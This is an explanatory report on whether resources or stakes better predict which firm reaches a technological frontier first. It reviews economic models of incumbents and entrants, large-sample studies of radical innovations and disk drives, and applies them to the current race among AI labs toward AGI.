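# Resources or stakes: which better predicts who reaches a technological frontier first

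## What it means to have resources, to have stakes and to be first

In a technology race, several firms pursue the same new technology at once, each hoping to reach it first. Firms have raced for the mainframe computer, the office copier and the smartphone, and several are now racing for advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

Two simple rules for predicting the winner are to pick the firm that can spend the most or the firm that most needs to win. The argument for the first is that a rich firm can pay for more attempts and survive more failures. The argument for the second is that money helps a project only once someone decides to spend it there, and a firm with no other source of income will probably decide sooner.

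The rules already point to different companies in AI. In June 2026, forecasters answering Metaculus' question *Who will develop the first AGI?* gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 33.1% chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person. They gave Anthropic 26.4% and OpenAI 21.6%. Alphabet, by far the richest of the three, was the most likely single winner, but the two younger companies, which sell little besides AI, had a combined 48% chance.

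### Resources and stakes

A firm's **resources** are the money, staff, equipment, data and, in AI, computing power it can put into the race. Rented equipment counts too, since a rented computer does the same work as an owned one. The total matters less if the resources are of the wrong kind. A supermarket chain, for example, may have more cash than a rocket company but none of the engineers needed to build a rocket. Helfat and Lieberman (2002), in *The birth of capabilities*, found that the more closely a firm's existing resources resembled those an industry required, the more likely the firm was to enter that industry and survive there.

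A firm's **stakes** are how much its future or purpose depends on reaching the frontier. They have three parts, whose effects do not all go in the same direction.

A firm's **survival stake** is the share of its future that it loses if it does not reach the frontier. In *Seven reasons I wouldn’t count Google out*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that Google can probably carry on without winning much of the market for language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, while OpenAI and Anthropic have little else to fall back on.

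A **mission** is a declared purpose that guides whom a firm hires and which distractions it refuses. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. A firm can declare a mission without acting on it, so better evidence would be people or business it turned away because of the mission. Not every mission is to be first, and a company that takes the word "responsible" seriously might have a reason to go slower.

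The **replacement loss** is the existing profit that a firm destroys if the new technology succeeds. For example, a typewriter maker that launches a good word processor loses typewriter sales. This loss reduces what the firm gains by winning, and a newcomer has no such loss. In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) give this as one reason to expect established firms to hang back. How much the loss should slow a sensible firm depends on what its rivals are about to do, and economists have modeled this dependence formally.

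### Three questions inside one contrast

People often describe a race as a contest between a mission-driven entrant and a well-funded incumbent. Chandy and Tellis describe the usual story. An inventor shows a new design to the established companies, meets indifference or hostility, struggles to raise the money, and eventually dominates the industry, then resists the next invention. This story conflates how much money a firm has, whether it sells the old product, and how much it stands to lose.

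When the race begins, a firm is an **incumbent** if it already sells the product the new technology would replace, and an **entrant** if it does not. When an invention had no obvious predecessor, Chandy and Tellis looked for whatever had met the same need before, such as a human answering service for the telephone answering machine.

Incumbents tend to be large because they have survived long enough to grow, so it is easy to mistake an effect of size for an effect of incumbency. Chandy and Tellis therefore recorded the two separately, counting a firm as large if it had more than 2,500 employees. They found that both incumbents and entrants introduced radical new products, and that each group included large and smaller firms.

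Chen, Williams and Agarwal (2012) distinguish "diversifying" entrants, which already exist in another industry, from "de novo" entrants, which are founded for the new one. This report uses **diversifying entrant** more narrowly, to mean a firm that is already large and rich in its other industry, as Apple was when it entered the phone business. Like an incumbent, such a firm has money, but it has no sales in the new industry to protect, and it can return to its original business if the venture fails.

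Another kind of entrant runs on other people's money, sometimes an incumbent's, and can be very rich. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand at the time of its filing. He also reads the company as conceding that it will lose to its rivals unless it manages "closing the loop", that is, building AI that improves its own successors. So the company has a declared mission, a high survival stake and the cash reserves of a very large firm. AI laboratories already had rich backers by 2016. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion to it and that Google had bought the laboratory DeepMind for $500 million.

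When one firm funds the work and another does it, whose stakes count depends on who has control. Anthropic's non-voting shares are held mainly by what the company calls strategic business partners, who therefore have few means of steering it towards protecting their own products. A backer with control might make the company it funds take account of what the backer would lose if the new technology replaced its products.

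| Contender | Resources | Replacement loss | Survival stake | Which rule backs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large incumbent | Large | Yes | Varies with how fast the old product fades | Resources |
| Small incumbent | Small | Yes | Often high | Stakes, weakly |
| Start-up with little money | Small | None | Nearly total | Stakes |
| Diversifying entrant | Large | None in this market | Usually low | Resources |
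| Start-up with an incumbent's money | Large | None of its own | Nearly total | Both |

Not every victory helps to choose between the rules. If a poor start-up beats a diversifying entrant, that is good evidence for stakes, because neither firm had an old product to protect and the loser had more to spend. If the start-up beats a large incumbent, stakes again look important, but it is unclear whether the incumbent cared too little about winning or had too much to lose by winning. If a rich start-up with everything at stake comes first, the result fits both rules equally well.

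### First at what?

The word "first" is as ambiguous as "incumbent". Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, insist that anyone who calls a firm a first mover should say whether it was first to produce the technology, introduce the product or develop the market. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, distinguish the "product pioneer", which builds the first working model, the "market pioneer", which makes the first sale, and the "early leader", which has the largest market share when sales begin to grow.

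The first organisation to develop a product, the first to sell it and the one that later dominates the market are often different. For the mainframe computer, Golder and Tellis name the University of Pennsylvania as product pioneer, for ENIAC. Remington-Rand made the first sale, to the US Census Bureau in 1951. IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

A firm can also be the first to build a new product good enough to displace the old one, a milestone that falls between the first sale and the first success at scale. New technologies usually start out worse than what they will replace. They then improve quickly, Chandy and Tellis explain, and may reach this milestone by giving customers more for their money than the old product does.

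A hypothetical race shows how much the choice of definitions matters. Suppose three firms want to make a heat battery that replaces a home's gas boiler. Ember is a start-up with forty staff and no other product, Northgate is a wealthy boiler maker, and Halden is an electronics giant.

- In year 1 Ember demonstrates a working unit.
- In year 3 Northgate sells the first few, to hotels, and then shelves the project because every unit costs it the sale of a boiler.
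- In year 6 Ember brings out a model that heats a house for less than gas does.
- In year 10 Halden, which started late, becomes the first to sell a million.

Which firm won this race depends on what counts as being first. The firm with the most at stake won if the test is the first prototype or the first product good enough to displace the boiler, but a rich firm won if the test is the first sale or the first success at scale.

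Defining "first" as "first at scale" also favors the resources rule. A prototype is often cheap enough for a poor firm to build, but reaching scale means paying for factories and then waiting for customers. Chandy and Tellis cite an average of 17.7 years from introduction to takeoff for products that appeared before the Second World War, and 5.8 years for later ones. A pioneer with little money may not last that long. Kellogg Insight's *The Second Mover Advantage* describes a common result, in which richer competitors enter quickly and win the market that the pioneer created.

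Researchers who agree on the kind of "first" can still disagree about who was first, because they draw the boundaries of a market differently. Golder and Tellis credit 3M's Thermofax of 1950 as the pioneer in copying machines and treat Xerox, which entered in 1959 against some 30 manufacturers, as a latecomer. Lieberman and Montgomery accept the dates but argue that the category is too broad and that Xerox pioneered the plain-paper copier.

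### The facts that each race must supply

Testing the two rules therefore requires a **milestone**, a dated, checkable achievement that counts as reaching the frontier in a given race. Reputation is a poor substitute. Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (May 2026) described how the public first thought OpenAI was unbeatable, then that Google was ahead, then Anthropic, as opinion swung towards whichever company had last released a striking model. Meanwhile, executives at all three were describing the race as neck and neck.

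Once the milestone is fixed, the same three facts matter whether the race is for electric cars, web search, smartphones, driverless cars, orbital rockets or language models: who reached the milestone first, what resources and stakes each contender had before anyone knew the result, and which committed entrants failed.

Failed pioneers are the easiest to leave out of the data. Golder and Tellis found that 17 of 36 market pioneers (47%) had failed, whereas earlier studies had mostly used databases that contained only survivors. Lieberman and Montgomery add that a market's available records may go back no further than the first firm to succeed in it, so the true pioneer is missing.

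An example shows why this matters to a forecaster. Suppose twenty desperate start-ups and two rich firms compete in each of many races, and a start-up wins half the time. The two groups then do equally well, but a given start-up has a one in forty chance of winning a race, while a given rich firm has a one in four chance. A forecaster who remembers only the winners will see an even contest and may back a particular start-up that is a tenth as likely to win as a particular rich firm.

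Evidence about stakes has to date from before the result, because success changes how people tell the story. More than half of the firms in PIMS, a widely used business database, classed themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis therefore relied where they could on sources from the period. Their best example is a magazine that in 1967 praised Howard Johnson's as the "pioneer in restaurant franchising", a description that would make most readers now think of McDonald's. Chandy and Tellis also preferred sources written as close to the event as possible.

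Circular reasoning is a worse danger than faulty memory when judging a firm's stakes. If one infers a firm's commitment from its victory, the stakes rule cannot fail, because it will count every winner as committed and every loser as complacent. Share of revenue from other products, hiring records and public promises are better evidence, provided that they predate the milestone.

Resources also need to be measured before the outcome. In Lieberman and Montgomery's example, Samsung earned high profits by being early with each generation of memory chips and reinvested them in being early with the next. A measure of its wealth taken after a win would include money that the win had brought in.

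### Transformative AI

Forecasters can examine the resources and stakes of the contenders in the AI race, but not yet its result. **Transformative AI** means AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term comes from Karnofsky, whose definition also includes effects comparable to those of the agricultural revolution. The first developer would decide, at least for a while, who may use such a system and what safeguards it has. Those decisions could affect everyone. Anthropic itself warns investors that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" and pose existential risks to humanity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

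The definition is awkward as a milestone because it names an effect that may become clear only years after somebody builds the system. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, found that most people who encountered the phrase misunderstood it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought it far from obvious what change on that scale would amount to. Karnofsky offered more concrete tests. One is whether AI can perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. An observer could at least try to date when AI passed this test, though Karnofsky cautioned that passing it would not strictly guarantee a transformation.

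Most prediction markets are about AGI instead, and their wording matters too. In November 2025, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gave OpenAI and Microsoft, listed as a single contender, a 29% chance, against 24% for Google and DeepMind. At about the same time, The Information reported that Google DeepMind was the favourite in two other Manifold markets on who would develop AGI first. The gap is small, and the favourites may have differed because different people were trading. Still, a laboratory that developed AGI first but kept it secret could lose a market on who reveals it first.

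## Why a rich leader may invest less than a newcomer

A firm that earns large profits from the old technology can afford to develop the new one, but it may gain less by doing so than a newcomer would. Economists have argued since the 1960s about when this makes the incumbent slower. Their best-known models seem to contradict each other, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what happens to an incumbent that does nothing.

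The same illustrative numbers apply to each model. A monopolist earns $100 million a year from the old technology. A firm with sole control of the new technology would earn $160 million a year.

### What a safe incumbent gains by inventing

*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) surveys this literature and begins with a model that Kenneth Arrow published in 1962. In the model, a monopolist keeps its current profit even if it invents nothing. Suppose that profit is 100 a year and a new technology would raise it to 160. The monopolist would gain only 60 a year by inventing it, while an outsider that earns nothing in this market would gain 160. If developing the technology costs the equivalent of 110 a year, the outsider will invest and the monopolist will not. Economists call this the **replacement effect**, because part of the monopolist's new profit replaces profit it already had.

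The outsider earns 160 only if the innovation is what Arrow called **drastic**, meaning that its owner can charge the full monopoly price for the new technology and still undercut the old one. If the innovation isn't drastic, the outsider must compete with the monopolist's old technology and might earn only 90, which is still more than 60.

Arrow was writing about cheaper ways to make the same product. With a new product, a monopolist can keep selling the old one beside it and charge different customers different prices. Gilbert describes cases in which this makes the new product worth more to the monopolist than to a newcomer. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, accept that this can happen when the two products suit different tastes, but not when the new one is simply better. According to Gilbert, the case for the replacement effect is strongest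 when the new product makes the old one obsolete.

### What changes when a rival is coming

In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption that the monopolist is safe from entry. In their model, the monopolist and an entrant bid for a patent on the new technology, and whoever spends more is certain to get it. Suppose an entrant with the patent would share the market with the incumbent, earning 90 a year and leaving the incumbent 40.

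The incumbent now earns 160 if it wins and 40 if it loses, a difference of 120. The entrant earns 90 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it won't bid more than 90. The incumbent can therefore bid slightly more than that and keep its monopoly. Economists call this **pre-emption**.

The old profit of 100 no longer counts in the calculation, because the incumbent cannot keep it by doing nothing. Its gain of 120 is 60 in extra profit, as before, plus 60 in old profit that it would otherwise lose to the entrant. Fear of losing its business can therefore drive an incumbent as well as a start-up.

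The incumbent outbids the entrant whenever a monopolist would earn more than two competing firms combined, as it would here (160 against 90 plus 40). A monopolist is usually expected to earn more because it could always copy whatever the two rivals would have done. Segal and Whinston, in *Antitrust in Innovative Industries*, point out that this argument fails if the monopolist has no access to the better product. With these numbers, an incumbent that could block the patent but not use the technology would keep 100 instead of 40, and that gain of 60 is too small to justify outbidding an entrant willing to bid 90.

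Pre-emption also works only if the patent is the only way into the market. If two different patents would each let the entrant in on the same terms, the incumbent must outbid the entrant for both. That costs at least 180 to protect 120, so the incumbent is better off letting the entrant in. If there are already many incumbents, none has a monopoly to defend. Gilbert cites a result by John Vickers that a newcomer may then bid more than any of them for a small improvement.

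If the innovation is drastic, an incumbent that loses the auction is left with nothing. Winning is therefore worth 160 to both the incumbent and the entrant, so the auction is tied.

### When nobody knows who will succeed, or when

In real research, unlike in an auction, the biggest spender may still fail. Reinganum (1982), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, modeled spending as raising a firm's chance of success without guaranteeing it, and found that this uncertainty breaks the tie in the entrant's favor.

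- *x* is the incumbent's success rate, its chance per year of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. At a rate of 0.2, a firm working alone would wait five years on average.
- *y* is the entrant's success rate.
- *V* is the prize, the value today of all future profits from the new technology. If the interest rate is 10%, then 160 a year for ever is worth 1,600.
- *π* is the incumbent's current profit of 100 a year, which stops as soon as either firm succeeds.
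- *r* is the interest rate, here 0.1.

Assume that each firm chooses its success rate once and pays the whole cost of its research up front. (Reinganum's firms pay as they go. Paying up front shortens the algebra and leaves the ranking the same.) Before subtracting that cost, the race is worth:

- to the incumbent, (π + xV) / (r + x + y)
- to the entrant, yV / (r + x + y)

Dividing a yearly income by r + x + y gives its value today if it lasts until either firm succeeds. With r at 0.1, an income of 100 a year for ever would be worth 100 / 0.1, or 1,000. If both firms have a success rate of 0.2, the income will probably stop within a few years, so it is worth only 100 / 0.5, or 200.

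A firm deciding whether to try harder cares about how much its value rises with a little more effort. Differentiating each expression with respect to the firm's own success rate gives this marginal benefit:

- for the incumbent, (V(r + y) − π) / (r + x + y)²
- for the entrant, V(r + x) / (r + x + y)²

The two expressions have the same form except for the −π. When the incumbent speeds up its research, it also ends its old profit sooner, while the entrant has no such profit to lose. If both firms research at a rate of 0.2, raising its own rate by 0.01 is worth about 19 to the entrant and 15 to the incumbent.

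The incumbent therefore invests less if both firms face the same costs and each increase in speed costs more than the last. Suppose instead that it worked at least as hard as the entrant, so that x is at least y. Its marginal cost would then be at least as high as the entrant's. Each firm invests until its marginal benefit equals its marginal cost, so the incumbent's marginal benefit would also have to be at least as high. That requires V(y − x) to be at least π, which is impossible because V(y − x) is zero or negative when x is at least y, and π is 100.

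The effect can be small. If the cost of research rises with the square of the success rate and the entrant chooses a rate of 0.2 a year, the incumbent chooses about 0.17 and has a 46% chance of being first. If research is so expensive that the entrant manages only 0.02, an average wait of fifty years, the incumbent's chance falls to 34%. If the discovery is so close that the entrant's rate is 1, the incumbent's chance is 49%, because an incumbent that expects to lose its old profit soon anyway has little reason to protect it.

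Reinganum later extended the model to many challengers and a series of drastic innovations, and the leader still invested less than each challenger. With nine challengers, the leader has less than a one in ten chance of making the next discovery. It will usually lose its position, although any given challenger is only slightly more likely than the leader to make that discovery.

### Fast races and slow ones

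Reinganum's result is guaranteed to hold only for drastic or nearly drastic innovations. If the firms would share the market after an entrant's victory, as in the auction, the incumbent still doesn't want to end its old profit early, but it also wants to avoid being left with 40.

Putting the auction's numbers into the same equations shows which force is stronger. Suppose both firms have the same success rate, *z*. The top line of the marginal benefit is then 60 + 1,200z for the incumbent and 90 + 900z for the entrant. The 60 is Arrow's gain, and the 1,200 is the auction's gain of 120 a year, valued at 10% interest. (The bottom line is the same for both firms, so the top line is enough to compare them.)

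| Success rate of each firm | Shared market: incumbent | Shared market: entrant | Drastic: incumbent | Drastic: entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (slow race) | 84 | 108 | 92 | 192 |
| 0.1 | 180 | 180 | 220 | 320 |
| 0.3 (fast race) | 420 | 360 | 540 | 640 |

In a slow race, the incumbent has the weaker incentive in both cases, much as Arrow thought. In a fast race for a market that the firms would share, the incumbent has the stronger incentive, as Gilbert and Newbery thought. With these numbers, the switch happens when the success rate exceeds the interest rate. Gilbert reports that an incumbent may invest at more than twice the entrant's rate if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one. Igami set out to measure the two forces in the disk-drive industry in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2011).

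An incumbent may ignore a technology for years, then spend heavily on it once a rival seems close to succeeding. Both decisions can be sensible given what it knew at the time. Whether it still reaches the frontier first depends on how much of the lost time it can make up.

### How a small lead can end a race

In the model above, past research has no effect on a firm's chances today, so a firm that has worked on the problem for ten years is no closer to solving it than one that began this morning. Doraszelski (2003) calls such models "memoryless." In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues assumed instead that experience improves a firm's chances, and found that even a tiny lead can then be decisive.

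Suppose the prize would cover the research costs of one firm but not two, so both would expect a loss if they kept going to the end. Firm A starts a day before firm B and stays a day ahead in experience. If both continue, A will be the first to reach the point where it can expect a profit from continuing even against a rival. A will then stay in the race, so B, still expecting a loss, will quit. B can foresee this, so it never starts, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as A's.

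The argument fails if B can leapfrog A. If the research has two stages, B may by luck make the preliminary discovery while A is still looking for it, and then A may be the one to quit. In another race that Fudenberg and colleagues studied, each firm learns of its rival's progress only after a delay, so B can overtake A before A notices. A firm one step behind may then gamble on a burst of expensive effort, but a firm two steps behind gives up.

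A lead should therefore be safest where progress is steady and visible, but even there the leader may slow down. In Doraszelski's simulations, a firm with a large stock of knowledge can cut back on research and rely on what it already knows, and the firm behind sometimes invests more to catch up.

In another model that Gilbert describes, a firm can also deter its rivals without having the most experience if it values the prize more, can wait longer for its money or does research more cheaply. The last two sound like advantages of a rich firm.

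### Selling the invention, or answering it late

An entrant that invents something does not have to compete with the incumbent, because one firm could sell its rights to the other. In the auction example, the two firms earn 130 between them if they compete, but a single owner of both technologies would earn 160. If they split the extra 30 evenly, the entrant would earn 105 and the incumbent 55. The incumbent would then gain 105 by winning the race instead of losing it, the same as the entrant, so it would no longer have a reason to outbid the entrant.

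Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, concludes that if firms can trade patents, an entrant that is better at research always wins. His conclusion depends on the patent sale going through, and competition authorities may object if it creates a monopoly.

The prospect of a deal also makes an incumbent's research budget harder to interpret. Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, show that an incumbent may want a laboratory just to improve its bargaining position, since an entrant will accept a lower price from a firm that could imitate its invention. An incumbent that expects to license the invention cheaply may rely on the entrant's research instead of doing its own. According to *How Entrepreneurs Affect the Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity*, Gans and Stern found it "something of an economic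 puzzle" that start-ups ever enter a market instead of selling.

Patent law can reverse the result of Arrow's model. Parra (2019), in *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, considers an entrant whose invention infringes the leader's patent and who must pay the leader for the profit it destroys. In the running example, a payment of 100 would cut the entrant's gain from 160 to 60, the same as the incumbent's. Parra finds that if such payments are likely enough, challengers invest less than the leader throughout the life of the patent. Parra also finds that the leader invests more as its patent nears expiry, because it has less existing profit to lose.

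An incumbent may also choose to wait. *Disruptive Timing* models an incumbent that must pay a fixed cost and give up what it has learned about the old technology if it switches to a new one. While the new technology is immature, the incumbent may be better off losing some customers to the entrant, then switching later and sharing the market. Such an incumbent chooses not to be first, so coming second doesn't show that it misjudged the technology. The entrant can exploit this caution by entering when a response is least attractive to the incumbent.

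### Where money comes in

In the models so far, wealth gives a firm no advantage. An entrant with 160 to gain spends as though it could raise that much. In practice it may have 20 in the bank and investors who doubt its engineers, and then it can lose to an incumbent with much less to gain. The resources rule depends heavily on this gap between what an entrant would like to spend and what it can raise. Joseph Schumpeter, whose work started the debate that Gilbert surveys, thought that large firms offered a more stable platform for research. A large firm also gains more from a cheaper production process, since it saves money on more units.

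The profit models also leave out the survival stake. A start-up that wins a drastic innovation gains 160, and so does a diversifying entrant with a vast business elsewhere. Neither has an old product in this market to protect, so the start-up has no reason in these models to try harder. If start-ups still beat such firms to the frontier, the explanation must lie outside the models, perhaps in how the firms work internally.

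### Firms that have the money and still come late

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark argued in 1990 that an established firm can understand every part of a new product and still fail to build it well. They distinguished knowledge of components from knowledge of how components fit together, which they called architectural knowledge. A maker of large ceiling fans, for instance, knows about motors and blades, but in a portable fan the size and arrangement of those parts affect one another in new ways.

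An established firm organizes itself around its existing design. It has a motor team and a blade team, and each has learned which questions to ask the other and which it can safely ignore. Those habits save time while the design stays the same. When the design changes, the teams keep ignoring things that now matter and may take a long time to notice, whereas a newcomer has fewer habits to unlearn.

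In the profit models, an incumbent comes late because it has chosen to spend less, whereas in Henderson and Clark's theory it may spend more than anyone else and still come late. Their theory also implies that a modest-looking rearrangement of familiar parts can be more dangerous to an incumbent than a new component, because a firm that needs a new science at least knows it has to hire people with that expertise.

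Clayton Christensen, who studied disk drives among other industries, attributed the problem to how firms choose projects. A well-run firm asks its best customers what they want and gives its engineers money to provide it. Some technologies start out worse by those customers' standards and appeal only to a small or less profitable market. Middle managers give these technologies few resources, even if the firm's own laboratory invented them. Newcomers sell them to customers who want them, and improve them until they are good enough for the incumbent's customers as well.

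Christensen expected incumbents to lead even in difficult and expensive innovations if their main customers wanted the first version, and to lag in simple ones if those customers did not. Arrow's 60 and 160 do not depend on who the first buyers are. Christensen's theory also suggests putting the project in a separate unit with its own customers as a remedy. If the replacement effect were the whole explanation, a separate unit would help only if the parent let it take the parent's sales.

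### Mission as a way to hire

A mission could help a firm in a race by attracting skilled people who will accept lower pay. Suppose an engineer has an offer of $300,000 a year from a rich firm but would take $100,000 less to work on something she believes in. A start-up with the right mission can hire her for a little over $200,000, so it can hire more people like her than the rich firm could with the same money. If skilled people are the scarcest input, this could offset much of a rich rival's advantage. It would help less in a race that depends mainly on factories.

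Keeping employees who joined for the mission may matter more than hiring them. In models where experience counts, a firm's lead consists partly of what its staff know, and a rival can gain some of that lead by hiring them away. Mission-driven employees should be harder to tempt and more willing to stay through the years when the firm has nothing to sell.

A mission also has drawbacks. It limits recruits to people who share it, and staff who took a pay cut for the cause may leave together if they think the leadership has abandoned it. A wealthy company can also fund a unit with a mission, although recruits may reasonably wonder what will happen to the unit when it threatens the parent's main product.

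Some of the profit models allow one firm to do research more cheaply than another, without explaining why. A mission is one possible reason.

### What to look for in the six races

Several of these explanations fit the bare fact that an incumbent came second, so the cases need evidence about how it happened.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement effect | The incumbent holds back while its old product is profitable and no rival is close | The incumbent, unprompted, launches a product that destroys its own sales |
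| Pre-emption | The incumbent's spending jumps when a credible rival appears | The incumbent sees the rival coming and still spends little |
| Head start | Firms that fall behind quit early, even with money left | Firms that start years late often catch up |
| Shortage of money | Entrants with working technology run out of cash | Entrants with little revenue raise all they need |
| Henderson and Clark | The incumbent spends heavily and knows all the parts, but its product is late or poor | Incumbents that spend as much as entrants do as well |
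| Christensen | The incumbent has an early prototype and shelves it because its main customers do not want it | The main customers were asking for the product and the incumbent still lagged |
| Mission | Before the firm is winning, skilled people take less pay to join it or turn down more to stay | Staff go wherever the pay is highest |

If start-ups repeatedly beat diversifying entrants, that would point to focus, mission or the fear of going out of business. Repeated wins by diversifying entrants would suggest that the apparent advantage of having everything at stake often comes only from having no old product to protect.

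## How often established firms came first in large samples

An established firm's failure makes a better story than its survival, so a list of famous cases will probably exaggerate how often newcomers win. Chandy and Tellis made this criticism of the research available in 2000, most of which covered one specialized industry at a time, and set out to count how often newcomers won.

### Household and office products since 1850

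The study covered all 49 categories of consumer durables and office products that sold more than a million units in 1994. It identified 93 significant innovations introduced in these categories after 1850 and found reliable information on 64, from the mechanical refrigerator of 1851 to the digital high-definition television of 1998. Three experts gave each one two scores from 1 to 9, one for how much its core technology differed from the previous product's and one for how much more it offered users. The 53 innovations that averaged at least 5 on both scales counted as radical. The study treated the first firm to sell each product as the winner, regardless of what happened to the firm later.

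By this measure the contest was close to a draw. Entrants introduced 53% of the radical innovations and incumbents 47%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Size mattered more, and it worked in opposite directions for the two groups. (The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.)

| | Up to 2,500 employees | More than 2,500 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 42% (22 innovations) | 11% (6) |
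| Incumbents | 17% (9) | 30% (16) |

Most of the winning entrants were small, while most of the winning incumbents were large.

Incumbents introduced 27% of the radical innovations before the Second World War and 74% after it. The share from large firms rose from 17% to 74% between the same two periods.

Chandy and Tellis suggest two reasons for the reversal. Products had become too complex for an inventor in a garage, and many large firms had reorganized themselves into self-governing divisions. A division that does not sell the old product has no reason to protect it, even if its parent company does. Hattori-Seiko, a leading maker of mechanical watches, had two of its divisions compete over new designs, and in 1969 it became the first firm to sell an analog quartz watch. Chandy and Tellis did not measure complexity or internal organization, so both reasons remain guesses. The 74% figure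 is based on only 23 postwar innovations. If those were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from just over half to nearly nine in ten.

Nationality made some difference too. Large firms introduced a third of the American innovations but 55% of those from other countries. This fits the expectation that American start-ups would do better than foreign ones because they could raise venture capital more easily.

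Large firms look much stronger relative to their number. They never made up more than 0.25% of American manufacturers in the census figures, which start in 1909, yet they introduced a third of the American innovations. On those numbers, a large manufacturer was roughly two hundred times as likely as a smaller one to introduce one of these products.

That comparison overstates the advantage of large firms. The remaining 99.75% include sawmills and bakeries that never tried to build a television, and a firm with thousands of employees should produce more of almost anything than a firm with twenty. A forecaster needs to know how many firms of each kind tried, and Chandy and Tellis did not collect those numbers.

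The sample also includes only products in categories that eventually sold in volume, so it leaves out inventions that nobody wanted. This may matter little for a race toward something that will clearly be important, but it makes the sample useless for estimating how often start-ups succeed with new products.

Chandy and Tellis also did not measure what each firm spent on the project or what it stood to lose, so their data leave out much of what happened at Haloid, the company that later renamed itself Xerox. Their table includes Haloid among nine smaller incumbents. It counts as an incumbent because it already sold photographic copiers when it introduced its dry-ink copier. Kodak and other large firms had already turned the technology down. Haloid put in $25,000, equal to 18% of its net income for 1947, but this was still far too little. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research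 organization, did much of the research, and the United States Signal Corps added a grant of $120,000. So a modest firm took a serious risk, partly with outside money, and beat much richer incumbents.

### What makes an established firm invest

Chandy, Prabhu and Antia (2002), in *What Will the Future Bring?*, came closer to separating resources from stakes. They argued that a dominant firm is wealthier than its weaker rivals, has invested more in the old technology, and has a larger share of the old market. They expected wealth to increase its investment in a new technology and the other two factors to reduce it, because managers find it hard to abandon a course they have invested heavily in or done well from. Those two factors resemble the replacement loss, but this explanation is psychological and does not depend on managers calculating their profits correctly.

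The first test used a business simulation in which teams of MBA students ran 40 companies in eight separate industries. Each company sold an established product and could pay to develop a radically new one.

A second simulation, with 30 companies, tested what happens when managers expect different things of the same technology. After four rounds, each team received a memo from an invented consulting firm. In two industries, the memo warned that the new technology would probably make existing products obsolete. In two others, it predicted that the technology would make existing products more effective. The remaining teams read either that the technology would have no effect or that its effect was unknown. All the teams could apply for interest-free loans, which reduced the chance that early winners would invest more simply because they had more cash.

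For the third study, Chandy and colleagues asked managers at 189 American retail banks about internet banking in 1999 and 2000, and combined their answers with each bank's accounts. The question was still open because, at the end of 1999, customers could carry out transactions online at only 319 of the country's 10,239 banks.

The table shows how much each factor affected a firm's investment in the new technology relative to the old. A value of 0.40 means that when the factor rises by one standard deviation, relative investment rises by 0.40 standard deviations (a common measure of how widely firms differ).

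| Factor | First simulation | Second simulation | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | +0.40 | +1.24 | +0.22 |
| Past investment in the old technology | −0.08 | −0.17 | −3.37 |
| Share of the old market | −0.20 | −1.04 | +3.38 |
| All three combined | +0.40 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Expecting the old product to become obsolete | not tested | +0.24 | +0.12 |
| Expecting the old product to improve | not tested | −0.52 | 0.00 |

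Wealth increased investment in all three studies, and dominant firms invested more overall. Compared with firms that expected no effect on their old product, firms that expected it to become obsolete invested more. Firms that expected it to benefit invested less in the simulation and about the same in the survey.

The results for the old business are less certain. In both simulations, the effect of past investment was too weak to be sure of. Among the banks, market share had the opposite of the predicted effect. But the two very large bank figures, −3.37 and +3.38, nearly cancel out. This is probably because banks with more assets almost always have more deposits, and the analysis could not separate the two effects. Chandy and colleagues advise caution about these figures.

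The most useful result for a forecaster is that the threat of obsolescence increased investment more among dominant firms than among weak ones, in both the second simulation and the bank survey. A dominant firm has more to lose from obsolescence and more money to respond with, so resources and stakes favor the same firm. A rival that boasts of making an incumbent's product obsolete may therefore prompt the incumbent to invest more.

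In the real banks, however, these effects were small. Dominance, expectations and the other factors in the analysis together explained only 14% of the differences in investment. The strongest predictor was managers' willingness to damage sales of their existing products, with an effect of +0.24, twice that of dominance. Only about one bank in ten, fewer than twenty in all, counted as expecting obsolescence. In the second simulation, each memo predicting obsolescence or improvement appeared in just two industries, so an oddity in one industry could look like an effect of the memo.

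These studies covered only incumbents and measured how much they invested, not when they succeeded. The results can help identify which incumbent will invest the most, but not whether it will beat a start-up.

### Disk drives, where incumbents were late

The best-known evidence for start-ups comes from disk drives, which store a computer's data. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) recalls a friend's remark that geneticists study fruit flies because each generation lives and dies within a day. Disk-drive makers also came and went quickly, which made them convenient to study. Every few years the industry moved to a smaller disk, and many leading firms did not survive the change.

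Igami confirms that incumbents were slow. Across five disk sizes, only about half of them ever adopted the next size, and those that did took about two years longer than the entrants.

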